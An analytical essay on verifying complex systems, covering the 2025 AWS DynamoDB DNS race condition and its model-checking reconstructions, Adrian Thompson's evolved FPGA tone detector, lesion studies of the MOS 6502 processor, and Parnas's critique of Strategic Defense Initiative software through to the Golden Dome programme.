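AWS had formal models of many parts of DynamoDB but none of its DNS automation. Ten days after the outage, Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a simple model of that automation from the company's summary. The model had one Planner and two Enactors, and one of its invariants was that no Enactor may delete the plan in force. The checker quickly produced a sequence of events very like the one in the outage. Younas acknowledged that he had the benefit of hindsight and had to guess at details of the real system.

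The computer scientist Murat Demirbas then used ChatGPT to translate this model into TLA+, as he described in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025). The translation treated everything an Enactor did as a single step that nothing could interrupt, so the race no longer appeared. It reappeared when he split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. A modeller who had made the same simplification before the outage would have missed the race and been falsely confident in the design.

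AWS also built a TLA+ model, with help from its AI assistant Amazon Q. Howard said that the original design was correct, but that the code had drifted from it in small details over the years. He concluded that a model written at the beginning would not necessarily have prevented the outage. This is fair, but Newcombe and colleagues had recommended keeping models and using them to check later changes. A model that was detailed enough and updated with the code would have had a good chance of exposing the race.

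AI may reduce the work of keeping a model up to date. Howard's team gave Amazon Q the model and the source code and asked it to find inconsistencies between them. Some were harmless simplifications in the model, and others had led to the race. The engineers had a fix by 22 October and had installed it in every region by 28 October. An AI comparison is still much weaker than a proof that the code matches the model. When the team used the same assistant to search the logs, it identified an effect of the failure as the cause.

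The speed of the repair counts against the strongest version of Rosenberg's argument. The system had evolved by accumulation, but a team still owned it, understood it well enough to repair it, and could explain the failure precisely within days. On the evening of 19 October, though, the same team did not understand its own code well enough to know that the failure was possible.

### A normal accident?

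The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people design and run them. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see at the time. The systems are also tightly coupled, so one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Perrow thought extra safety devices could make such systems worse by adding interactions. One of his main examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

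Much of this matches the AWS outage. Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog about system failures, counted five mechanisms that combined to cause it: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the ability to return to an old plan. AWS had added all five for reliability. With only one Enactor, the race could not have happened. The coupling was also tight, since everything that had to connect through DynamoDB's main address in Virginia began failing immediately.

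Perrow's critics reply that accidents like these usually have ordinary causes that people could have removed. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, pointed out that a valve had stuck open at a similar plant before the Three Mile Island accident, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Brooker and Desai cite comparable evidence for software. In a 2014 study, Yuan and colleagues found that mishandled non-fatal errors had triggered 92 percent of the catastrophic failures they examined in distributed systems.

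Several causes of the AWS outage were ordinary in this sense. Checking a condition and acting on it later, when it may no longer be true, is a classic programming mistake. Felipe (2025) suggested on a TLA+ mailing list that this approach had worked at AWS for so long that nobody thought it would be a problem. The code that saved the old plan could not handle a missing one, which closely resembles the mishandled errors in the 2014 study. AWS also had earlier evidence that failures could spread. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a previous DynamoDB failure in the same region that affected other services.

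The race is obvious in a three-step model, but somebody built that model after learning which three steps mattered. Before the outage, engineers would have had to pick those steps out from all the other interactions in AWS. Entropic Thoughts, another blog, quotes someone who was surprised that nobody had caught a race that sounded obvious. The critics are right that AWS could have prevented this accident, but that doesn't mean AWS could find every such fault beforehand.

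Perrow's theory is more convincing about how the failure spread than about why it had to happen. Even the coupling was partly a choice. Howard said that AWS had been dividing DynamoDB into cells, separate copies that each serve some of the customers, but had not yet divided the DNS management. Each cell will have its own address and DNS automation, so a similar race condition should disable one cell instead of the whole region. This adds complexity, but it loosens the coupling, in the spirit of Perrow's advice, and helps against faults that nobody has found.

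### If lives had depended on it

The outage was an infrastructure failure. AWS reported errors and delays, not injuries, and nobody can estimate the failure rate of flight software from it. DynamoDB's errors lasted two hours and 52 minutes, including the time for old DNS answers to expire. Even if all of that counts as downtime, a service with no other failures that year would have been available 99.97 percent of the time, which is respectable for a database but far too low for flight controls. AWS could also stop its DNS automation worldwide and leave the existing addresses in place while engineers worked on a fix, whereas a pilot cannot pause an aircraft in the air.

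The lessons about redundancy and recovery do apply to safety-critical systems. Three Enactors running the same program protect against a broken machine but not against a mistake in the program, and the same is true of three identical flight computers. The lease manager worked in normal use but failed when every lease needed renewing at once, so its record in normal use was weak evidence that it could handle a restart. The safety case for a medical or industrial system needs separate evidence that the system can restart after a total loss, with operators who have practised the procedure.

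Infrastructure can also become safety-critical without its builders intending it. During the outage, people phoning companies that used Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, got busy tones, error messages or silence. If a hospital ran its urgent advice line on the same service, patients would depend on DynamoDB's clean-up process. The hospital would also need a way to answer calls without AWS.

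## A circuit produced by artificial evolution

AWS's engineers could explain the outage within days, partly because somebody had written each piece of their system for a reason. A system evolved by search has no designers who can explain its parts. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced a tiny and extreme example by evolving an electronic circuit on a real chip. He described it in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996).

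The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading new settings into the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours with a logic function such as AND and send on the result, or pass a neighbour's signal straight across. A string of 1,800 bits specified the whole circuit. No combination of bits could damage the chip, so a program could try any of them.

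The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The tones were square waves, which switch back and forth between high and low. A circuit with a clock could easily tell them apart by counting ticks while the input stays high. At a million ticks a second, it would count 500 for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. But Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacted within about five nanoseconds, whereas the slow tone takes a millisecond to repeat, 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

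### Breeding from the best scores

Thompson began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A desktop computer loaded each string onto the chip and played the resulting circuit ten half-second bursts of tone, five slow and five fast, in random order. An electronic integrator measured the output voltage during each burst. Apart from some calibration, the score was proportional to |V₁ − V₁₀|, where V₁ is the average output during the slow tone and V₁₀ the average during the fast one. Because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, a circuit could score well whichever tone produced the higher output.

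The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 from parents picked at random, with a bias towards high scores, so that the best string had on average twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. With a probability of 0.7, it joined the first part of one parent's string to the rest of another's. It also flipped random bits, an average of 2.7 per string. Then it tested the new generation and repeated the process.

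Thompson had difficulty finding a suitable score. His earlier experiments recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, and they failed because slight improvements did not raise the score. A circuit that merely copies its input to its output is high half the time for both tones, so it should score zero. Small measurement effects gave such circuits slightly more than that, and the search got stuck on them until Thompson adjusted the formula.

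None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best one had a constant 5-volt output and scored just above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit more or less copied its input. By generation 1,100, the output was almost steady at 5 volts for the slow tone but still copied the fast one. This behaviour then disappeared from the best circuits, and some of the waveforms that replaced it would, in Thompson's words, "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that were gone by about generation 4,100. Thompson ran the program to generation 5,000 and saw no further change.

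The program tested at most 250,000 strings out of about 10⁵⁴² possible ones. Testing each circuit took five seconds, so the run lasted two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

### Thirty-two cells

The final circuit was full of feedback loops and had no obvious modules. Thompson first removed from the diagram everything with no route to the output, which left about half of the cells and wires. To find out which of the 100 cells mattered, he then wrote a program that picked a cell at random and clamped its output at 0 or 1. If the circuit's score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the cell clamped and tried another.

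Some cells had so little influence that clamping any one of them made no measurable difference, but clamping them all together did. Thompson had to check these by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch an occasional spike. Eventually he could clamp all but 32 cells without affecting the circuit's behaviour.

He had not rewarded small circuits. He tentatively suggested that genetic algorithms like his can favour circuits that most mutations leave unharmed, and that a circuit with fewer working cells has fewer places where a mutation can do harm.

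The 32 cells included several, shaded grey in Thompson's diagrams, whose outputs had no path to the circuit's output. Clamping most of these caused only stray pulses or a short delay. But clamping one in the bottom right corner severely damaged performance, although no neighbouring cell used its result. Two other signals did pass through that cell. Thompson suggested that the grey cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

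Such effects are possible because a logic cell is a group of transistors that amplifies voltages. Its output usually goes quickly to one of two extremes, which engineers call 0 and 1. This simplification is reliable only if designers follow certain rules, mainly about feedback. A signal that loops back to affect its own source must wait for the cells to settle, usually until a clock ticks. Thompson's score did not penalise circuits that broke these rules.

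### How the circuit measured a pulse

Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, published a much more thorough analysis in 1999. They first drew the circuit's diagram as if its cells were ordinary logic gates. The diagram had three parts. Parts A and B contained several feedback loops. Part C, which produced the circuit's output, was a single loop that could hold a value.

The diagram showed that a high input shut down the loops in A and B. An AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 regardless of the other, so a fixed value at one gate can block a loop and fix the next gate's output. Every gate in A and B was expected to reach a fixed value within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high and stay there until the input went low again.

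The next test used single pulses instead of continuous tones. The circuit had not received single pulses during its evolution, but it classified them correctly. Its output changed only after the input fell, and settled within 200 nanoseconds. So the circuit responded to how long the input had been high (500 or 50 microseconds), although nothing seemed to happen inside it during that time.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. Chips of this type draw power mostly when their internal voltages change, and the power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse. They also connected many of the internal signals, one at a time, to an outside pin. Sometimes the extra connection altered the circuit's behaviour or stopped it, but they still observed at least one signal from each loop while the circuit was working, and saw no activity. In case very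 short pulses were circulating unseen, they built a detector from two spare cells on the chip, but it found none.

The researchers also tried to reproduce the circuit. A digital simulation never distinguished the tones, even when they varied the delays and stray capacitances over a wide range. A version built from separate small chips, with similar relative delays, also failed. Both copies had the right logic, so the circuit must have depended on some property of the original chip that they lacked. The omission was obvious here because the copies did not work. An omission is more dangerous when the simulated system works and the real one does not, as might happen with a car trained on simulated roads.

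Thompson and Layzell found their most useful clue in the circuit's first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations had changed details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

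This allowed them to explain most of the final circuit. When a pulse ends, part A starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation depend on the length of the pulse. Parts B and C turn this difference into a steady output, which C then holds. The process relies on precise delays in the connections from A to the other two parts. All the grey cells lie on or next to those connections, and changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells, so these cells seem to have been fine-tuning the timing.

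Thompson and Layzell still did not know how part A came to start differently after a long pulse. They ruled out hidden activity, gates hovering between 0 and 1, and the chip warming itself up. Their best guess was that some unintended capacitance slowly gained or lost charge while the input was high, but they could not confirm it.

### Functional decomposition and its absence

Thompson explained why such circuits are hard to study. To design one on paper, an engineer would need equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Since this is impractical, engineers divide circuits into parts with separate functions and restrict how those parts can interact. Thompson's genetic algorithm didn't need this division or these restrictions because it evaluated only the behaviour of the whole circuit.

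Studying a machine by working out what each part is for may not work on an evolved circuit, because one cell can contribute to several things at once, or matter only because it slows down a signal next to it. The method partly worked here, since Part C holds the output much as a designed memory element would. But the most interesting function, measuring time, did not belong to any component in the diagram.

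Thompson and Layzell argued that engineers could still get useful answers to more precise questions. One such question is whether an evolved circuit might run normally for a long time and then suddenly behave differently, which a five-second test would almost never catch. They concluded that this was very unlikely, because all the logic in the circuit returns to the same fixed state every time the input goes high, so small changes can't build up over millions of cycles.

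This is a real result, and they obtained it without knowing how the circuit measured time, but it covers only the circuit's logic. The unidentified physical effect may change as the chip ages, and nobody can say how fast without knowing what the effect is.

They also suggested that in critical applications, engineers could surround an evolved circuit with a simpler mechanism, perhaps a formally verified one, that detects failures and resets the circuit to a safe state. This would work well for failures that are easy to recognise, such as an output that flickers when it should be steady. It wouldn't help much if the output were steady but wrong, since a monitor could detect that only by distinguishing the tones itself.

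### What the test left out

While the circuit was evolving, the chip's temperature stayed within about five degrees of 31°C. Thompson later warmed the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The circuit still mostly worked, but its output was no longer quite steady for one of the two tones. He thought it unreasonable to expect more, because the circuit's only time reference was the speed of its components, which changes with temperature.

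The circuit's performance also depended on its physical location. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. He and Layzell later found that the circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

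Researchers could not easily repeat this work for years, because the manufacturer discontinued the chip and makers of later chips kept the meaning of their configuration bits secret. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used a newer chip whose configuration format other people had worked out. They evolved an oscillator, a simpler circuit than Thompson's tone detector. When they loaded it onto three other chips of the same model, it gave no output on two and oscillated at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency enormously until the output dropped to zero, but the output recovered when the chip cooled.

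Some of this variation comes from differences between the chips rather than from evolution. Whitley and colleagues also designed an oscillator by hand and ran it on four chips, where its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz. Ordinary digital designs tolerate such differences because their designers allow enough time for the slowest cell to finish.

The evolved oscillator also lacked a steady rhythm. The test counted how many times the voltage rose past a threshold in one second, and gave higher scores to circuits whose count was close to the target. The winner's output stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals, which produced roughly the right number of pulses. Anyone who asked for an oscillator would presumably want evenly spaced pulses, but the score did not measure spacing.

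Selection can be relied on to produce only what the fitness test measures. If every candidate runs on one warm chip, a circuit that works on any chip at any temperature scores no higher than one that works only on that chip when it is warm. The search may still produce the more general circuit. Thompson's circuit handled single pulses, which it had not encountered during evolution, but the fitness test did not reward this ability.

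### Evolving for robustness

Thompson proposed to add the missing conditions to the test by evaluating each candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could work in parallel, so this would not slow down the evolution. He acknowledged that success was uncertain, because he couldn't expose the circuits to every combination of conditions.

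He and Layzell later did much of this, as reported in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). They again evolved a tone detector, but tested the candidates across a range of operating conditions and supplied a 6 MHz clock signal, which the circuits could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock. It also behaved exactly the same in a digital simulation as on the chip, although the experimenters had not required this.

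The simulation also showed many brief signals of a kind that human designers usually avoid, which is a reason not to expect a conventional design from such a test.

The robust circuit was unconventional in its details, but its logic diagram was enough to predict what it did. This is strong evidence that evolution alone did not make the first circuit obscure. A circuit that has to work under many conditions cannot depend on the quirks of any one of them, and the earlier simulation had left out those quirks.

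A less ambitious approach is to evolve a separate circuit for each set of conditions. An article in Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes an AND gate evolved for 27°C that gave a false response as the temperature rose towards 180°C. The researchers evolved another gate for 180°C, and proposed covering a wide temperature range with several circuits, each working over a small part of it. This approach relies on something else to switch between the circuits at the right moment.

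Testing a circuit under more conditions still only samples the conditions it could meet. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, a task with only 64 possible inputs. When they scored candidates on only some of the inputs, the search did not produce a circuit that was right on all 64, even when they chose a new random selection every generation. A circuit's performance usually changes gradually with temperature, but multiplication has the discontinuity that Dijkstra warned about, so testing at a few temperatures gives much better evidence about the temperatures in between than testing a few multiplications gives about the others.

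### Lesions in a microprocessor

Thompson's clamping experiments resemble neuroscientists' studies of what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied this method and several others to a system that people had designed and already understood, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers and the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its main transistors were connected. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games.

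In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked which of the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* the processor could still start. They counted a game as lost if its first picture never appeared.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
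| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one transistor too many.)

The transistors that only *Donkey Kong* needed belong to general-purpose parts of the chip, such as circuits for adding numbers, so it would be a mistake to call them *Donkey Kong* transistors. That game happened to need those parts while starting up, and the others did not. The lesions showed which transistors each game needed, but almost nothing about what those transistors did.

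The other methods had similar trouble. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as some neurons respond to light. But the five that Jonas and Kording displayed had no direct role in setting the brightness. A statistical method for finding which regions influence each other got some of the connections right and missed others. Another method picked out the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real features of the chip, but they do not explain how it carries out an instruction.

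Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had made the same point with an imaginary experiment. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that somebody has hit with a hammer, and finds that the ones that show no picture all have damage to the video card. She has shown that the card is necessary for a picture, but not how it works. Brown thought the problem was that neuroscience had many findings but no strong theory to connect them.

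The processor had a clear functional decomposition, and the methods still failed to find it. Their failure to find one in an evolved system or a trained neural network is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Jonas and Kording blamed the methods, and thought that better experiments and theories would have helped. They would have learned more from the lesions if they had been able to make the processor repeat a single operation, and they could have looked for an adder if they had known that processors contain them.

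Thompson and Layzell got further partly because they fed the circuit one pulse at a time and used the theory of digital logic to predict what should happen during the pulse. This showed them exactly where the theory stopped working. They also had a much smaller system to study, but the analysis still took months.

But method cannot be the whole explanation. A complete wiring diagram of the 6502 was enough to make a working copy, because its designers followed rules under which the diagram determines the behaviour. Thompson's circuit could not be copied from a complete logic diagram, which left out a physical effect that the circuit depended on. Better statistics would not have revealed that effect; somebody would have had to study the physics of that particular chip.

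## The software for the Strategic Defense Initiative

A missile defence is harder to test than Thompson's chip, because an enemy will choose the conditions that matter most. Thompson could warm his chip with a light bulb whenever he wanted to know how heat affected the circuit. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars. In June 1985 David Parnas, who had proposed that modules should hide design decisions, resigned from its advisory panel on computing, arguing that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software.

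### Half an hour of battle

A long-range missile is easiest to hit in its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when it is large, fragile and very bright. It then releases a carrier called a bus, which sends about ten warheads along slightly different paths and may scatter decoys among them. Warheads and decoys coast through space together for 20 to 30 minutes. When they re-enter the atmosphere, the air slows the light decoys more than the heavy warheads, but by then the defence may have only 40 seconds left. These figures come from the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the report of the panel that Parnas had left.

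The planners wanted at least one layer of sensors and weapons for each phase of a missile's flight, with some of the weapons in orbit. Parnas (1985) wrote in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that the software had to detect an attack, work out where the missiles came from and where they were going, tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons, aim the weapons and judge whether each shot had succeeded. People would have little time to intervene. An earlier government study had estimated that the software would need about ten million instructions.

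### Why Parnas resigned

Parnas did not object to weapons research. He consulted for the US Navy and had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft. The panel's members could earn $1,000 a day, according to *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985). Parnas made up his mind after the first meeting and sent eight short essays with his letter of resignation.

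Parnas first pointed out that the designers could not know their targets in advance. Software that aims weapons relies on assumptions about its targets to decide how often to measure their positions, which irregularities to filter out as noise and which features identify a warhead. The Soviet Union could change some of these features on the day of the attack. It could also jam or destroy parts of the defence, so nobody could predict which sensors, weapons and communication links would be working, or how much computing the battle would require. Parnas had seen software cope with broken equipment only when failures were rare, independent and familiar, and when the system had spare capacity and could miss a deadline without lasting harm.

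His next premise was that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before needing it. Even minor changes to military aircraft software require extensive ground tests, followed by flights that closely imitate battle, and bugs still appear in combat. A realistic test of SDI would have required a large nuclear attack.

Programmers would also have no time to repair the software during an attack, which might be over in 30 minutes. With earlier military systems, programmers had flown to Navy ships by helicopter to modify programs, and in Vietnam they had left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers.

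These three points would matter much less if engineers could write large programs correctly the first time. Parnas thought that they could not, and that such programs become reliable only through use and correction. One reason was the discontinuity that Dijkstra had described. Another was that programmers work by trial and error, and companies release a program once they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy the managers, without knowing that it is correct. Better methods helped less than their supporters claimed. In 1977 two Navy research centres asked Parnas to rebuild one of their programs using the best academic methods. They expected the job to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. He found that the methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and that using them well required experience of building similar systems, which nobody had in the case of SDI.

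He also considered formal proof. The proved programs he had seen were well under 500 lines long, but researchers have since proved longer ones, so that objection no longer holds. A proof also needs a specification, however, and a useful one for SDI would have had to include the missing facts about the enemy.

Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

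### Trust and success

Parnas argued that the software could not be trusted, which is a weaker claim than saying it could not work. An untested system may work perfectly the first time, even if nobody had good grounds to expect it. Parnas sometimes went further and wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted. His premises support the claim about trust much better than the stronger claim, and the claim about trust was enough for his purpose. Parnas (1986) argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that Americans could not abandon deterrence, the threat of nuclear retaliation, if they did not trust the defence.

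How much trust a defence needs depends on its purpose. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that a defence need not be perfect to have a deterrent effect. The Eastport Study Group expected the earliest versions mainly to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed.

If both sides think a missile defence has an even chance of working, a Soviet planner has a good reason not to attack, but an American president has no good reason to give up retaliatory missiles. McCarthy and the Eastport group were therefore defending a more modest aim than Reagan's, at least for the early versions of the system.

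### No law against it

McCarthy's paper is a draft from July 1985 that ends with the addresses of two members of Congress. He wrote that no law of computer science prevents a program from being reliable if it can't be tested in wartime. Many programs already had parts for emergencies that were too dangerous or expensive to stage, and engineers had ways to make those parts reliable, including simulation and proof. His best example was AT&T's program for electronic telephone switching, which he said was also about ten million instructions long and worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. He also wrote that critics could not know how hard the SDI software would be, because physicists had not yet chosen the sensors and weapons.

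He was right that there is no such law, but Parnas's argument did not depend on one, because a program may be reliable without anyone being able to show it. The telephone example is more relevant, since it suggests that people can come to trust a large program without a full rehearsal. Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president at Bell Laboratories, made a similar comparison when he debated Parnas before a Senate subcommittee that December. Parnas replied that people had used the telephone system extensively and that it did not have to work against an enemy trying to make it fail (Gordon 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). The enemy is the more important difference, because ordinary callers do not look for a pattern of calls that will break the exchange.

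Twenty years later, Halpern (2005), in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, argued that software is unusually easy to test because testing does not damage it, it never wears out, and it always gives the same output for the same input under the same conditions. He thought bugs survive because customers won't pay to remove them, and guessed that a thoroughly debugged copy of Microsoft Word would cost nearly $2,000 instead of $200. He argued that a government trying to prevent a nuclear disaster could afford equally thorough debugging.

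Consistency helps testers because they can repeat a failure and confirm that they have fixed it. But a program can be consistently wrong, like the averaging function that always returns 0 for the same two large numbers. With more money, testers could run more tests, but they still wouldn't know the enemy's plans.

Halpern was more persuasive about which parts of the problem are well understood. A few observations are enough to predict the path of a warhead coasting through space, and people who launch satellites routinely do similar calculations. He also doubted that a country with only a few missiles, such as North Korea or Iran, would necessarily have good decoys. If he was right, the uncertainty about targets mattered less for the limited defence he had in mind. But this was a judgment about what those countries could build, and he expected it to hold only for some years.

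### Battle groups that fight alone

The Eastport group, which included Parnas's former colleagues on the panel, accepted much of his case. Its members wrote that the software would certainly contain errors and that nobody could test the whole defence without a war. They rejected the contractors' designs they had seen because those designs needed software too sophisticated to build and test. But they thought engineers could develop suitable software within several years if they chose a simpler design.

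The contractors had followed an earlier model in which every sensor and weapon had all the information relevant to its job. The Eastport panel instead proposed small battle groups of sensors and weapons, each able to fight by itself. A battle group would send summaries up a chain of command and receive general orders, such as permission to fire. Without close coordination, two weapons would sometimes shoot at the same missile, but the panel's preliminary simulations suggested that the system would need only about 20 percent more shots as a result. The design would also let engineers test one battle group thoroughly and infer how the others would behave.

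That inference depends on the battle groups failing independently. Suppose there are 100 of them, each with an 80 percent chance of working. If their failures are independent, about 80 will work, and there is almost no chance that fewer than 60 will. If one shared fault causes all the failures, there is an 80 percent chance that every group works and a 20 percent chance that none does. The average is 80 in both cases, but a country could rely much more on the first defence.

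To avoid shared faults, the panel suggested that different suppliers could build different groups with their own hardware and software. This would help with ordinary programming mistakes, but if every supplier assumed that decoys cool faster than warheads, a decoy with a heater might fool all their systems. Loose coordination limits the size of the software and the spread of a failure, but does much less to address ignorance of the enemy. Some coordination would still be needed, for example to stop too many warheads from reaching the same area. The panel admitted that this coordination would be difficult to test directly and would depend on simulation. Parnas told the senators that his criticisms applied to decentralised designs too.

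### Simulating an enemy

Commander James Offutt, the SDI official to whom Parnas had addressed his resignation, told Mohr that current programming techniques would probably not be reliable enough, but he was convinced that the programme could test its software realistically by simulating possible events on computers. The Eastport Study Group was more cautious, and thought that simulation of unprecedented thoroughness could "largely (but not completely)" replace traditional testing.

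Simulation is good at finding some of the faults that worried Parnas. Engineers can launch thousands of simulated missiles, disable satellites during a battle, and rerun it after every change to the software. They can discover that a program crashes, misses its deadlines or collapses under heavy load, as AWS's lease manager did.

However, a simulated attack contains only what its designers put into it. Suppose the software measures the temperature of each object in space for a minute and classifies anything that cools by more than five degrees as a decoy. The simulator's designers assume that decoys cool by ten degrees and warheads by one, so the software sorts every object correctly in a million simulated attacks. If the enemy puts a small heater in each decoy, the software will classify every decoy as a warhead, and the defense may run out of interceptors. The simulations could not reveal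 this weakness because every run used the same assumption about cooling.

An enemy also undermines the statistics of testing, which depend on drawing inputs at random from the operational profile, because the enemy chooses the profile and may do so after studying the defence. A defence that fails against one in a million of the attacks in its profile will almost certainly survive a random attack, but it will almost certainly fail if the enemy discovers the exception and uses it.

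McCarthy pointed out that the attacker has a similar difficulty. Decoys and other devices for getting past a defence also depend on programs that are hard to debug, and their designers can't test them against the real defence. This makes an attack riskier and so helps deterrence, but the defenders can't infer from it whether their own system would work.

Simulation can suffice when something other than its designers' imagination limits what can happen. For example, physics limits how a coasting warhead can move, and engineers can compare their model of that motion with test flights. Simulation can also support a narrow claim, such as that a defence will stop a particular missile carrying known decoys, if measurements show that the simulated missile and decoys behave like the real ones. It cannot justify the claim that the defence will stop whatever a capable enemy sends.

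There are ways to reduce the gap. The Eastport group wanted substantial funding for "red teams" that would invent attacks, and such a team might well think of the heater. It also wanted several simulators, with independent people to check them, because a single official simulator would probably become secret and narrow. A proof could cover every cooling rate between zero and ten degrees a minute instead of a sample of rates, though somebody would still have to choose the range. Real tests are necessary even without an enemy because, as the group noted, new sensors commonly produce surprises when first used.

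### Simulations and flight tests today

The United States never built the shield that Reagan described. It has a more limited network of radars, satellites and interceptors called the Missile Defense System. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) assesses this system every year. In *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E concluded that the system had shown it could defend the US homeland against a small number of ballistic missiles with simple countermeasures.

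DOT&E also found serious gaps in the simulations. Since 2021 it had warned that adversaries were developing missiles faster than the Missile Defense Agency, which runs most of the programme, was producing realistic targets and computer models of them. Independent reviewers had been approving the agency's models faster, but there was still no approved model of Patriot, a widely used air and missile defence. The agency had also not fully validated its models of the debris left by a successful interception. Debris matters because a sensor may have to find the next warhead among the fragments of the last one. If a simulation leaves out most of the fragments, a defence that works against one missile may appear to work equally well against twenty.

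Flight tests could supply the missing data, but DOT&E wrote that the Missile Defense Agency often designed them to demonstrate a new capability rather than to imitate battle. In June 2025, for instance, a new radar tracked a real target representing an intercontinental missile, but the interception was simulated. The agency planned to use the flight to validate its simulations of the radar. Such a test can show whether the simulated radar detects what the real one does, but it provides no direct evidence about whether an interceptor would hit the target.

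The agency had also been developing a detailed digital simulation of the whole system, but it withdrew the funding in fiscal year 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E concluded that nobody could fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a simulation. The congressional audit *Missile Defense* (GAO, 2024) found that the agency was testing its next interceptor with simulations that did not fully represent how the military would use it.

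Some regional defences have now had the realistic trial that Parnas said SDI could never have. American ships engaged Iranian missiles aimed at Israel in fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and Patriot batteries have fought in Ukraine and Qatar. DOT&E reported that the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of real events had helped it improve software and identify features missing from its tests. This fits Parnas's view that software improves through use, but it also means his premises about testing and repair no longer fully apply to regional defences, whose operators may survive one raid and correct the software before the next. Those premises still apply to a large nuclear attack on the United States.

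### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, revives much of Reagan's ambition. It would use thousands of satellites, some carrying interceptors, to help stop ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the first milestone test, on 24 June 2026, a "full mission success" and said the programme was making Reagan's vision a reality (NDTV Profit 2026, *What Is Golden Dome?*). The targets he described were drones and cruise missiles, so the test is very weak evidence that the system could stop intercontinental missiles with decoys.

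Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, said the first two large tests were designed to validate software and the links between sensors and weapons. He also said his office wanted to learn where the system fails, which is a better reason for testing than producing a perfect demonstration. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) quotes him as saying the architecture is based on "disaggregation", which resembles the Eastport group's idea. But the Pentagon has not published the design, so outsiders cannot judge whether its parts would fail independently.

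Gibson's office planned bigger tests over the following year if Congress provided the money. In November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed a deep cut to the programme's $17 billion request (Lawrence 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The deputy director said work was continuing with funds already committed (DefenseScoop 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*). Hegseth has also moved to limit the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, according to NDTV Profit. A weaker test office would leave fewer people able to check claims about the programme, even if the tests went well.

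Parnas was too sweeping when he said that large software becomes reliable only through use in the field. Engineers have since proved substantial programs correct, and a simulation that agrees with flight tests can justify some confidence in a radar's tracking software before any war. But his premise that the targets are unknown still holds, and DOT&E's warnings about outdated models of enemy missiles support it. A country with a few simple missiles may be predictable enough for a limited defence, but Russia or China can design new decoys to defeat Golden Dome as they watch the United States build it.

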